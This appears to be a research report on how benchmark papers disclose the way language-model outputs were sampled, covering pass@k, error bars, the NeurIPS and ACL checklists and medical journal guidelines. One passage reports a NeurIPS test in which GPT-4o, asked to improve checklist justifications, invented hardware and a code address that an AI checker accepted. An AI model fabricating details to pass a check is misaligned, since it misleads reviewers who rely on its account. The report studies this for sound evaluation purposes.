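# Enforcing the disclosure of how AI outputs were sampled: conference checklists, journals, model cards, outside evaluators and the EU Code of Practice

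## What a sampling disclosure must contain and what enforcing it involves

Researchers and companies compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software running the model picks one, usually with some randomness, so the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Whoever publishes a score has therefore decided how many answers to draw, under what settings, and which to count. These decisions make up the sampling procedure, and a sampling disclosure is a published or filed statement of them.

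Without a sampling disclosure, two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Conferences, journals, AI companies, outside testers and regulators can each demand one, but they differ widely in their power to check whether it is true.

### Several honest scores for one model

Temperature is the setting that controls how much a model's outputs vary between attempts. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a higher one it picks less likely tokens more often. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. One cause is how a provider's servers batch requests.

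If a model has a 0.3 probability of solving each task in a benchmark on every attempt, independently of its other attempts, then its pass@1, the share of tasks it solves on a single attempt, is 30%. Evaluators often average pass@1 over several runs (a run is the model going through the whole evaluation once), which makes the figure less noisy but doesn't change what it measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. With five attempts at each task, the probability that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so the same model's pass@5 is about 83%.

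A user with five answers and no answer key still has to choose one. Under a majority vote, the evaluator submits the most common answer. If the model's wrong attempts at a task all agree with each other, the vote succeeds only when at least three of the five attempts are right, and the score falls to 16%. If no two wrong attempts agree, two right ones are enough, and the score rises to 47%. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report 16%, 30% (one attempt), 47% or 83% (at least one of five attempts right) for the same model.

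Best-of-n is the more general practice of drawing n outputs and submitting the one that a selection rule rates highest. How much it helps depends on the rule. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short programming problems. Codex-S solved 37.7% of them with one sample per problem. Drawing 100 samples and submitting the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 100 samples passed the tests raised it to 77.5%, but that rule picks answers using the tests that grade them, which nobody can do in ordinary use.

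The best temperature also depends on the metric. For one smaller model in the same study, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts help when only one has to succeed. An evaluator who uses the same temperature for both metrics will get a lower score than the model could achieve on at least one of them.

A reader also cannot calculate pass@5 from pass@1 alone. The 83% holds only because every task in the example is equally hard. A model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@5 of 30%. A benchmark's pass@k is an average of one curve per task, as an appendix to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains, and the average success rate does not determine the shape of those curves.

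### Estimating pass@k

Evaluators do not know a model's true probability of success on a task, so they have to estimate pass@k from attempts. Drawing exactly k attempts per task and looking for a success gives a noisy answer. The standard method, which Chen and colleagues introduced, is to draw a larger number n, count the c successes, and compute for each task

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. The benchmark's score is the average of this quantity over the tasks.

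If three of ten attempts succeed and k = 5, the standard estimator gives 1 − 21/252, about 92%, because 21 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts include only failures. Putting the observed success rate into the earlier formula instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. Here it gives 83%, which is correct only because the observed rate of 0.3 happens to equal the true rate in the first example. A model with a true rate of 0.3 will sometimes succeed once in ten attempts and sometimes five times. Over all possible outcomes, the earlier formula averages 76%, while the standard estimator averages the correct 83%.

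The pass@k estimator assumes that the n attempts are independent draws from the model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a misuse in which n is the number of test cases run on a single program, though ten test cases on one program are still one attempt. Even when used properly, pass@k ranks models less reliably when attempts are few. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues found in simulations and on competition mathematics that rankings by average accuracy stabilize with fewer attempts than rankings by pass@k. A reader who sees "pass@5" therefore needs to know n as well as k.

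### What an error bar covers

An error bar is a range drawn around a score to show its uncertainty. The uncertainty has two sources. Repeating a test on the same questions changes the score because the model's answers vary, and swapping in another equally good set of questions changes it because some questions are harder than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that they add up. For N independently chosen questions with K answers to each,

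variance of the score = (Q + A/K) / N

where Q is the variance in the model's chance of success from question to question, and A is the average variance among repeated answers to one question. More answers shrink A/K and leave Q untouched.

Miller works out the case where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Q equal to 1/12 and A equal to 1/6. With those values, the average score over ten runs of a 198-question test, the size of the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points if it covers only the repeated attempts and 2.2 points if it also covers the choice of questions. A chart could show either figure after "±", and the smaller one would make the result look more than twice as precise.

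The narrow error bar is correct for a claim about these 198 questions alone, but a claim about skill at questions of this kind, which is how most people read a benchmark, needs the wide one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The choice of questions matters even for a model with no randomness. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each answers the same way every time. The draw of questions alone gives the number right a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

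To support a claim that one model narrowly leads another, a paper also has to publish question-level results or the error of the difference between their scores. When both models answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together with the difficulty of the set, so comparing them question by question can detect smaller differences. An error bar on each model's own score does not allow this analysis. On the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at about 11 points for two separately computed scores with one answer per question, and at between 2 and 4 points with paired questions and averaged answers.

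Lowering the temperature to get narrower error bars is a mistake, as Miller warns, because it changes what the evaluation measures. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, its answers no longer vary between attempts. It always gives its more probable answer, which is correct on three quarters of the questions, so its score rises to 75%.

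### The facts to state

A usable disclosure covers eight facts.

- The model version, and the provider that served it if that was not the developer. Providers can cut answers short or ignore a setting, and scores suffer.
- The number of attempts per task. Five attempts with any success counted and five runs averaged both use five answers per task, and in the first example above they give 83% and 30%.
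- The settings, temperature above all, and for reasoning models the level of reasoning effort. "Default" is not enough: Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from a research organisation that runs its own tests, lists common software packages for GPQA-Diamond with default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0.
- The limit on tokens or time. Epoch AI found that one open model, gpt-oss 120B, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and some providers allow fewer.
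- The rule for selecting or combining outputs, including any selection among settings. For an outside model, GPT-Neo, Chen and colleagues reported the best result from three temperatures, and said so.
- The number of runs, including any that the author left out of the score. On the 198-question test above, single runs would scatter with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and the best of five would on average sit some 3.4 points above their mean.
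- Exclusions. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems could have a true score on all 500 anywhere from 67% to 71%. Failed requests need a rule too, since an evaluator may retry them, drop them or mark them wrong.
- What the error bar covers: repeated attempts, the choice of questions or both, and whether it shows a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.

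All of this fits in a short paragraph. An invented example:

> We tested the 3 March version of Model X through the developer's own interface. We ran all 198 questions ten times, with one attempt per question in each run, and retried failed requests until they succeeded. The score is the mean of all ten runs, none of which we discarded, and we did not select among outputs. We used a temperature of 1.0, high reasoning effort and a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. The error bar is one standard error and covers variation from both repeated attempts and the choice of questions.

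The sampling procedure is only one of the things that affect a score. It is part of elicitation, which also includes the prompts, tools, computing budget and other means evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. For models that act as agents, the surrounding software can matter more than temperature. Epoch AI reports that switching this software changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A complete sampling disclosure makes a score interpretable but does not give enough information for a full replication.

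### The work of an enforcer

Enforcing a disclosure rule involves stating it, collecting the disclosures, checking them, and acting when one is missing or false. Many bodies only state the rule. For instance, the draft practices in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* are for voluntary adoption. A rule must also be specific enough for violations to be identifiable. An author can comply with "describe your experimental settings" without reporting the number of attempts.

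Enforcers can check a disclosure for completeness (whether the author has stated the required facts) and for accuracy (whether the stated facts are true). Much confusion about enforcement comes from treating these as one check, when a disclosure can pass either and fail the other.

Checking a disclosure for completeness takes little effort, because the checker needs only the document and software can do much of the work. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, applied such a check to 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from public sources. At least one basic field needed to re-run the test was missing from 96.5% of them, and temperature was missing from 93.9%. Their tool reads structured records, so it may miss settings reported in an appendix but never transcribed, though this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. They show readers the gaps but deliberately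 assign no grades or pass mark. Completeness checks cannot catch false statements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, states that it addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying evaluations.

Checking a disclosure's accuracy requires access to the model or to the records. The obvious method is to run the test again, as Epoch AI did for GPQA. It found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own, which is decent evidence against widespread inflation on that benchmark but weaker evidence that the disclosures were accurate. In Epoch AI's own trials with gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, and varied by a similar amount even with the same setup. A developer could run the test five times, publish the best result as a single run, and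 still land inside that range. A re-run would then confirm the score even though the statement about sampling was false.

The checker has to see the logs to catch that. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs, including the model version and all settings, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. The logs are conclusive only if they include the runs the developer did not publish, and the developer usually holds the logs.

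Five groups share the work of enforcing disclosure. Conferences require authors to submit a checklist with each paper, which reviewers can compare with the text. Journals set reporting guidelines, and their editors can withhold publication until authors meet them. AI companies police themselves by deciding what goes into their model cards (also called system cards), the public documents that describe a model and its test results. Third-party evaluators test models they did not develop and can replace the developer's account with their own measurements. Regulators can make disclosure a legal requirement, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give a safety and security report, called the Model Report, to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models.

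## Conference checklists: the NeurIPS item on statistical significance and how it is checked

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest. Since 2021 its organisers have required authors to complete a broad checklist with every paper, which now has 16 questions. Item 7, on statistical significance, is the closest NeurIPS comes to a rule on sampling disclosure, but authors can satisfy it while leaving out most of the sampling procedure. The organisers reject papers that lack the checklist, but they assign nobody to check whether the answers are true.

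### How the item lost the number of runs

NeurIPS adopted its first checklist in 2019, in a programme that also included a policy on submitting code and a community challenge to reproduce results. A later version, *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), has a short section on experimental results. Authors tick a box if they have included the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the method for choosing the best settings, a definition of the statistic they report, and a measure of variation such as error bars. Another box covers any data they excluded. If answered honestly, these items would give readers much of what they need to interpret a language model's score.

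The 2021 checklist covered more topics but went into less detail on this one. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the conference's programme chairs that year, explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they wanted to cover ethics and societal impact as well as reproducibility, while keeping the burden on authors small. Recht (2025) quotes the item's successive wordings in *Standard Error of What Now*, a blog post attacking it. In 2021 the item was a single line on whether authors had reported errorbars, with variation across random seeds as the example. (A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so repeating an experiment with several seeds shows how far the result depends on chance.) It no longer included the exact number of runs. In 2023 the organisers began to accept other information about statistical significance, and in 2024 they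 added a long paragraph of guidelines.

The 2026 NeurIPS paper template still includes the guidelines. Under Item 7, authors now state whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about significance. They should answer "Yes" if error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests accompany at least the experiments that support the main claims. They should also name the source of variation that the error bars capture, explain the calculation and its assumptions, and say whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

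These requests matter because an unlabelled "±" could mean either a standard deviation or a standard error. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of their mean is just under 1 point, a difference of about a factor of three. NeurIPS also lets authors draw bars one standard error long, provided they say so. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who takes it for a 95% interval will be overconfident. This mistake is easy to make with AI companies' charts because, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, their error bars almost always show standard errors, when the charts have error bars at all.

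Another guideline warns against symmetric error bars that extend past the possible range. A model that gets 49 of 50 questions right scores 98%, with a standard error of about 2 points by the usual formula. An error bar of two standard errors on each side would reach 102%.

The guidelines' weakness is that their examples of variation suit researchers who train their own models. The examples are the split between training and test data, the random starting values of a network, the random drawing of some parameter, and the overall run. An author who tests a finished language model could fit repeated answers under "overall run", but nothing in the guidelines prompts the author to consider the choice of test questions.

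Nor does item 7 ask for the number of attempts per task, or for the rule that selected the outputs. Other items pick up some of the missing facts:

- Item 6 asks for test details and how the authors chose their settings, which should include temperature.
- Item 12, on licences, asks for the version of any model or dataset the authors used.
- Item 8, on computing resources, asks whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed experiments left out of the paper.
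- Item 2, on limitations, mentions "a few runs" as something authors should reflect on.

Item 8 comes closest to covering discarded runs. But an author can answer it by saying that preliminary experiments took another 200 hours of computing, without revealing that those hours included four runs of the main test with worse results.

### What happens to an answer

Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A". Under the template, they must also give a justification of one or two sentences, though this is optional according to a guidelines page that NeurIPS had online in April 2026. If they answer "Yes", they should point to the relevant section of the paper.

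A "No" is acceptable with a proper justification, and the organisers say that it is generally not grounds for rejection. In the template, the items on claims and on reproducibility carry a warning that reviewers will take a "No" badly, but item 7 does not. The template's example of a good reason for a "No" is that error bars would take too much computing. That can justify not repeating an expensive experiment, but it is a poor reason to omit error bars entirely, because an evaluator can calculate one from the question-by-question marks of a single run.

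For item 7, "N/A" should mean that the paper has no experiments. The general instructions also allow it to mean that the information is not available, which seems to cover an author who no longer knows how many runs were done.

Reviewers see the answers, and so do area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers. According to the template, the organisers will ask reviewers to use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) is weaker, telling reviewers to "feel free to use" the checklist as a tool. The review form has no field for the checklist. Reviewers rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. They can raise missing error bars under quality, where the handbook tells them to consider whether the evidence supports the claims.

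The handbook also lists the duties of area chairs and the senior area chairs above them. They find replacement reviewers, follow up on poor reviews, lead discussions and make recommendations. None of the task lists includes comparing the checklist with the paper.

The rules on appendices make a comparison even less likely. Authors may put all the evidence for their answers in supplementary material, which reviewers do not have to read, so an answer such as "Yes, see Appendix D" can go unchecked without anyone breaking a rule.

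In practice, whether item 7 is enforced depends on having a reviewer who cares about it. That reviewer can ask how many runs produced a score, and the area chair can include the question among those the authors must answer to have a chance of acceptance. Authors can reply with new results, but they cannot revise the paper during the response period. This can work well for a single paper, but the next paper may not get the same question.

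The only automatic penalty is for leaving out the checklist, which gets a paper desk-rejected, meaning that the organisers turn it down without review. The handbook sets specific penalties for plagiarism and for collusion between authors and reviewers, but not for a false checklist answer. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics requires enough information for others to reproduce the results, and NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate violations even after publication. Penalties can include revoking a paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions. The organisers could therefore punish an author who lied about the number of runs, but only if someone discovered the lie.

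Publication makes that a little more likely. In 2021 authors could drop the checklist from the final paper. NeurIPS now publishes it with the paper, after any revisions, and also publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Any reader can compare the checklist answers with the text.

### The ACL checklist

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main ones for research on language processing, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. ACL also used to ask for the exact number of training and evaluation runs for any result that involved multiple experiments, in the *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference. The current ACL Rolling Review checklist draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS list, but its question C3 is closer than that list to what a sampling disclosure needs. It asks for error bars or other summary statistics, and whether readers can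 tell if a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run.

| Checklist | Number of runs | Maximum, mean or single run | What the error bars cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist*, 2020 | Exact number | Definition of the statistic | Not specified |
| NeurIPS item, 2021 | Not requested | Not requested | Random seeds, as an example |
| NeurIPS item 7, 2026 | Not requested | Not requested | Requested, with method and assumptions |
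| ACL Rolling Review C3, current | Only through phrases such as "max across N random seeds" | Requested | Not specified |

The difference matters when a paper reports the best score from five runs beside an error bar calculated from all five. At NeurIPS, the author could label the error bar correctly and answer "Yes" without disclosing that the score is a maximum. At an ACL conference, the author would have to disclose this or answer falsely.

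ACL Rolling Review also desk-rejects submissions whose checklist answers systematically fail to point to a section or give a justification. Its notice *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) adds that incorrect or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection too. The notice also made the answers public, starting with EMNLP 2025. On paper, penalizing misleading answers is a real advance on the NeurIPS handbook, but it doesn't make them easier to detect. A reviewer who reads "mean of five runs" in both the checklist and the paper cannot know that there were eight.

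### Two answers from 2026

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, built a test in which language models answer a series of multiple-choice questions about a patient's hospital discharge summaries. They answered "No" to item 7 of the NeurIPS checklist. They explain that they ran 15 of the models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and that error bars "do not apply" to these models because their outputs are deterministic. They ran five other models at a temperature of 0.6 and two at the provider's default setting. They ran every model once and argue that the test is large enough for single-run scores to be stable.

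This is a good disclosure because it gives the number of runs, the temperatures and the reason for each choice, which is more than many "Yes" answers would convey. The argument about determinism is wrong, though the mistake is easy to make.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, gets 120 right, and never changes an answer. Ten runs would produce a score of 60% ten times, and an error bar calculated across the runs would have no length. But the choice of questions still leaves the score uncertain, as in Wang's true-or-false example. In the variance formula given earlier, the variation among repeated answers, A, is zero. Each question's chance of success is either 0 or 1, so the variance from question to question, Q, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Therefore

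standard error = √(0.24 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for proportions that ACL Rolling Review suggests to authors, give nearly the same range.

The same calculation works for a single run of a model whose answers vary between runs. The marks from one run already reflect both the choice of questions and the luck of each attempt, and their variance, Q + A, is again the score multiplied by one minus the score. Kim and colleagues could therefore have put an error bar on every model they tested without running any model twice.

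Their argument about size is stronger. The test has 8,036 questions about the content of the summaries, each paired with a question about where the evidence is. If the content questions were independent, a model that scored 60% on them would have a standard error of only about 0.5 points. They are not independent, because they come in sequences of about eight on each of 967 patients, and the authors designed some wrong options so that one mistake leads to the next. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of a patient's questions right, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The actual standard error lies between these two figures. The scores are therefore fairly stable, but a reader cannot tell whether a one-point gap between two models reflects a real difference.

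The checklist answers also differ from the paper's abstract, which gives 24 models and 12 medical experts where the answers give 22 and 11. These discrepancies look like leftovers from an earlier draft and don't undermine the results, but anyone who compared the answers with the paper would find them within minutes.

The other paper, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), presents a method that draws a pool of candidate outputs from a model and then picks a set that are both good and different from one another. The authors answer "Yes" to item 7. Their main charts show 95% t-intervals over independently drawn pools, with ten pools for one dataset and 100 for each of the other two. The authors say that every caption gives the number of pools and the type of interval.

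The number of pools is worth stating because a t-interval is wider for small samples, to account for their extra uncertainty. A 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean with ten pools and 1.98 with 100.

Intervals over pools cover only the randomness of drawing outputs, so for comparisons that support a claim, the authors also run tests over questions. These tests assume that if two methods were equally good, either would be as likely to come out ahead on any given question. They randomly flip the sign of each question's difference, repeat this many times, and count how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. This accounts for the choice of questions, which Kim and colleagues left out.

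A reviewer could check that most of this answer is complete by reading the captions. Its accuracy is harder to check, but the authors used public models and released their code with the command for each table and figure, so a sceptic could repeat the experiments. Like any re-run, this would not reveal pools that the authors drew but left out.

### Can software check the answers?

NeurIPS (2024) tested a language model as a checklist checker, but only as an optional aid to authors. The assistant read a paper and its draft checklist, then commented on each of the 15 questions the checklist had at the time. Authors submitted 234 papers to it. A survey afterwards drew 78 responses. More than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and more than 70% said they would change their paper. Authors had been more enthusiastic before using it. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate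 and 14 said it was too strict.

The organisers could check for changes in 40 cases where authors submitted the same paper twice. The authors changed at least one answer in 22 of these cases and at least one justification in 39. When they changed an answer, they more than doubled the length of its justification over half the time. The authors were volunteers and there was no comparison group, so the organisers do not claim that the assistant caused the changes. The counts also cover only edits to the checklist, so they do not show how many authors added a missing fact to the paper itself.

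The organisers then tested whether authors could game the assistant. They gave the checklist answers to another language model, GPT-4o, and told it to rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the paper. It had three rounds and kept the best version of each justification. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and invented a web address for the code, and the assistant accepted both.

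This result is more informative than the survey. Real improvements to disclosures and fabrications both make justifications longer and more specific, and the assistant could not reliably tell them apart. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably notice when a justification cites hardware that the paper never mentions. But even a better model could not detect runs that the author left out of both the paper and the checklist. NeurIPS concluded that the assistant may be a poor substitute for human review.

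Hiding the authors' answers from the checker makes the check harder to game. For *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wielinga (2026) removed the completed checklists from about 80 NeurIPS 2024 papers and had Gemini 3.0 Flash fill in the checklist from the text alone. Five people did the same for about 20 papers each, with some overlap so that Wielinga could measure how often they agreed.

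The model was most accurate, at around 94% or higher, on items with an obvious place in a paper, such as claims and experimental settings. Its accuracy was about 65% on broader impacts and 47% on licences. The high figures are partly due to how little some answers vary. If nearly every paper deserves a "Yes" on an item, a program that always answered "Yes" would also score highly.

The model sometimes answered "No" on item 7 because the error bars were in a separate supplementary file that it did not have. That can be fixed, but it is more troubling that item 7 was among the items on which the human annotators disagreed more. If people with the guidelines in front of them cannot agree on whether a paper meets them, an organiser would struggle to justify rejecting the paper for failing to. Whether error bars are "suitably and correctly defined" is much more a matter of opinion than how many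 runs were done.

Software of this kind could still help find papers where the authors answered "Yes" but an independent reading found nothing to support that answer. A person could then look at those papers first. This would be a completeness check, and someone would at least be responsible for a comparison that the NeurIPS handbook assigns to no one.

### The charge of ritual

Recht thinks the whole item is misguided. In his view, statistics at NeurIPS is a set of arbitrary rules for getting approval, and no one has explained whether the rules improve the thirty thousand papers he says authors submit. He notes that the organisers called the 2021 checklist experimental but had no control group. He also finds it absurd that authors must describe the assumptions behind their error bars but may withhold their code. He attributes that concession to the number of papers from companies.

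He is right about the lack of evidence. The assistant trial measured what authors thought of a tool and how they edited their answers, not whether item 7 makes published results more reliable. NeurIPS could test this, as it already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process, and biomedical journals have tested their own checklists in trials.

Recht's argument about small tests is less convincing. He argues that it is interesting if a machine can solve even one of the 15 questions on AIME, a mathematics competition, and that readers should look at the answers and forget about standard errors. An error bar is indeed irrelevant to the claim that a model *can* solve a problem, but readers still need to know the number of attempts. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time, and a reader who sees only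 the correct solution will badly misjudge the model.

Most papers also claim that one model or method beats another. If one model solves nine of the 15 problems and another solves eight, each score has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A reader with the answers would see, as Recht says, that the lead is a single question, but a reader who sees only "60% against 53%" in a table may not.

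The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to mandates more generally. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, quotes him as valuing preregistration (publishing a study's plan before carrying it out) but not wanting anyone to require it. Recht agrees that mandates should be rare and would keep only one, a stronger norm of openness in code, data and models.

Item 7 is a milder mandate than this debate suggests, because NeurIPS requires an answer but allows it to be "No". Even so, an author who ran a test once, and could otherwise have published the score without saying so, has to write "we ran each model once" in a document that NeurIPS will publish. Readers can then discount the result accordingly. Kim and colleagues, for example, had to write down the faulty reasoning behind their answer, so others can correct it.

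Open code would not replace such statements, because a script shows how an evaluation works but not how many times somebody ran it before choosing a result. Recht calls the 2021 question "not the worst question in the world", because it is useful to know whether a randomised method gives stable results. He directs most of his scorn at the paragraph on normal approximations and the formatting of error bars. NeurIPS could shorten that paragraph, restore the 2020 line on the exact number of runs, and borrow ACL's question about maximums, means and single runs. Authors could answer without using statistics, and a false answer would be a misstatement of fact rather than a debatable reading of "suitably".

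## Journal policies: reporting guidelines and editorial checks

Journals have more time than conferences to obtain missing details from authors. NeurIPS authors cannot revise a paper while they answer its reviewers, but a journal editor can ask how many runs produced a score and refuse to accept the paper until the answer is in the text. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports that authors at PLOS ONE, a large biomedical journal, took a median of about 40 days to return a revised manuscript, which is long enough to repeat most benchmark tests.

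Some journals also have staff who check submissions. At PLOS ONE, they screen each paper before an academic editor sees it, and for animal studies they confirm that an ethics committee approved the work. They could check in the same way whether a paper reports a model version or a temperature. After publication, a journal can correct or retract an article, and its editors can still receive complaints.

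Journals have made little use of these powers for language models. Most audited medical studies leave out the number of attempts, and a randomised trial suggests that requesting a checklist without verifying it has little effect.

### What the guidelines ask for

Medicine has some of the most detailed guidelines for studies of language models. One is TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) set out in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It covers research that develops, adapts or tests a model for health care, and has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems. Three subitems bear most directly on sampling:

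- 6a asks for the "LLM name, version, and last date of training".
- 6c asks how the model generated its text, including how consistent its outputs were and, where relevant, the "inference settings", such as the random seed, the temperature and the limit on tokens.
- 7c asks how the authors calculated the model's predictions and, for closed-source models, on what date they ran the model. (Providers can change a model without changing its name.)

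None of the three explicitly asks for the number of attempts per question or the rule for choosing among them. Authors who drew five answers and kept the best could satisfy 6c by giving the temperature. They should disclose the choice under 7c, but only if they consider it part of the calculation. Item 6c also doesn't apply to studies of a model used in a clinic, unless they also fall into another of the guideline's categories.

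A shorter medical checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, does better on this point. One of its six items is how researchers handled the randomness of the model's answers. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, say this involves the number of attempts, the method for combining several responses, and an analysis of how well the responses agree. A separate guideline, CHART, covers studies of chatbots that give clinical advice.

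Gallifant and colleagues encourage journals to enforce TRIPOD-LLM during submission and peer review, but they cannot require it, so each journal decides. Some authors follow it. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, published in April 2026, includes a completed checklist that matches each item to a section of the paper. An editor could use such a checklist to check completeness quickly.

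The Nature journals go further. Since 2017 they have required life-science authors to complete a reporting summary, which the journals publish with the paper. It grew out of a 2013 checklist and was designed for laboratory work, so its questions concern experiments in general. Authors state their sample sizes, any data they excluded, and whether their attempts to replicate the findings succeeded. An honest answer to the replication question would have to mention a repeat run that came out worse.

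Machine-learning journals rely more on reviewers' judgement. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asks its reviewers whether the evidence for a paper's claims is accurate, convincing and clear, and whether the paper would interest some of the journal's readers. Under the first criterion, a reviewer can object to a score reported without the number of runs behind it, and the editor can make acceptance conditional on adding that number. But as at NeurIPS, this depends on a reviewer thinking to ask.

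### A proposed standard for software engineering

Researchers who study programming tools have written their own guidelines. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) says, as a recommendation, that researchers "should" repeat their experiments and justify the number of repetitions, for example by calculating in advance how many they need or by adding runs until the averages stabilize.

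A newer, more exact proposal by Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, sets a minimum reporting standard that includes the model version, the temperature, the date and time of the test, the number of executions, the sampling procedure and the stopping criterion. The stopping criterion is easy to overlook, but if it isn't disclosed, an author could keep running a test until the average happened to look good, report every run, and still publish an inflated score.

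Under Ortin's own stopping rule, the evaluator starts with a minimum number of runs, calculates a confidence interval for the average score, and adds runs until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. He demonstrated the rule on the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced, with a minimum of 30 runs and a target width of one percentage point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met the target after 30 runs and a small Qwen model after 67, because the Qwen model's scores varied more.

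The demonstration shows a gap in the standard. Gemini averaged 93.4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 points either side. Ortin says this interval covers repeated runs on a fixed set of problems, but his list of required facts includes only the interval and its confidence level. Another author could follow the list without saying what the interval covers, and readers might assume it also covers the choice of problems.

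That would be a large mistake. Gemini's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points from run to run. Using the variance formula given earlier, the standard error of its average score is about 0.2 points if it accounts only for variation between runs, and about 1.6 points if it also accounts for the choice of problems. The wider interval would therefore extend about 3.2 points either side of the average, eight times as far as the published one.

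SafeLLM4SE is the work of a single researcher and dates from September 2026, and no journal appears to enforce it yet. Ortin has released software that runs the procedure, so authors could comply with little effort if a journal adopted it.

### How often published studies report sampling

Two audits have counted how often medical articles include these facts. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) covered 159 studies published up to June 2024 in journals ranked in the top tenth of their specialties. Only 15.1% of the studies clearly documented how they handled randomness, and 84.3% did not report the number of attempts.

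Suh and colleagues examined 246 radiology studies from late 2022 to the end of 2024 and found that 22.8% reported the number of attempts. In their main table, 16.7% reported temperature or a similar setting, though they also give a figure of 13.8% in the text. The highly ranked journals in the other audit therefore did no better at reporting the number of attempts, although the two samples differ too much for a close comparison.

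Ko and colleagues found that 96.9% of studies reported a model version, while Suh and colleagues found that only 27.6% reported an exact version. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Ko and colleagues accepted a name such as "GPT-4", while Suh and colleagues looked for the specific release. A journal that asks for "the version" would need to specify which it means.

Of the 56 radiology studies that gave a number of attempts, 51 had made more than one. This suggests that many authors who gave no number asked each question once and thought there was nothing to report. A reader can't tell those studies from ones where the authors asked several times and picked an answer. Nine of the 51 did not explain how they had combined the results.

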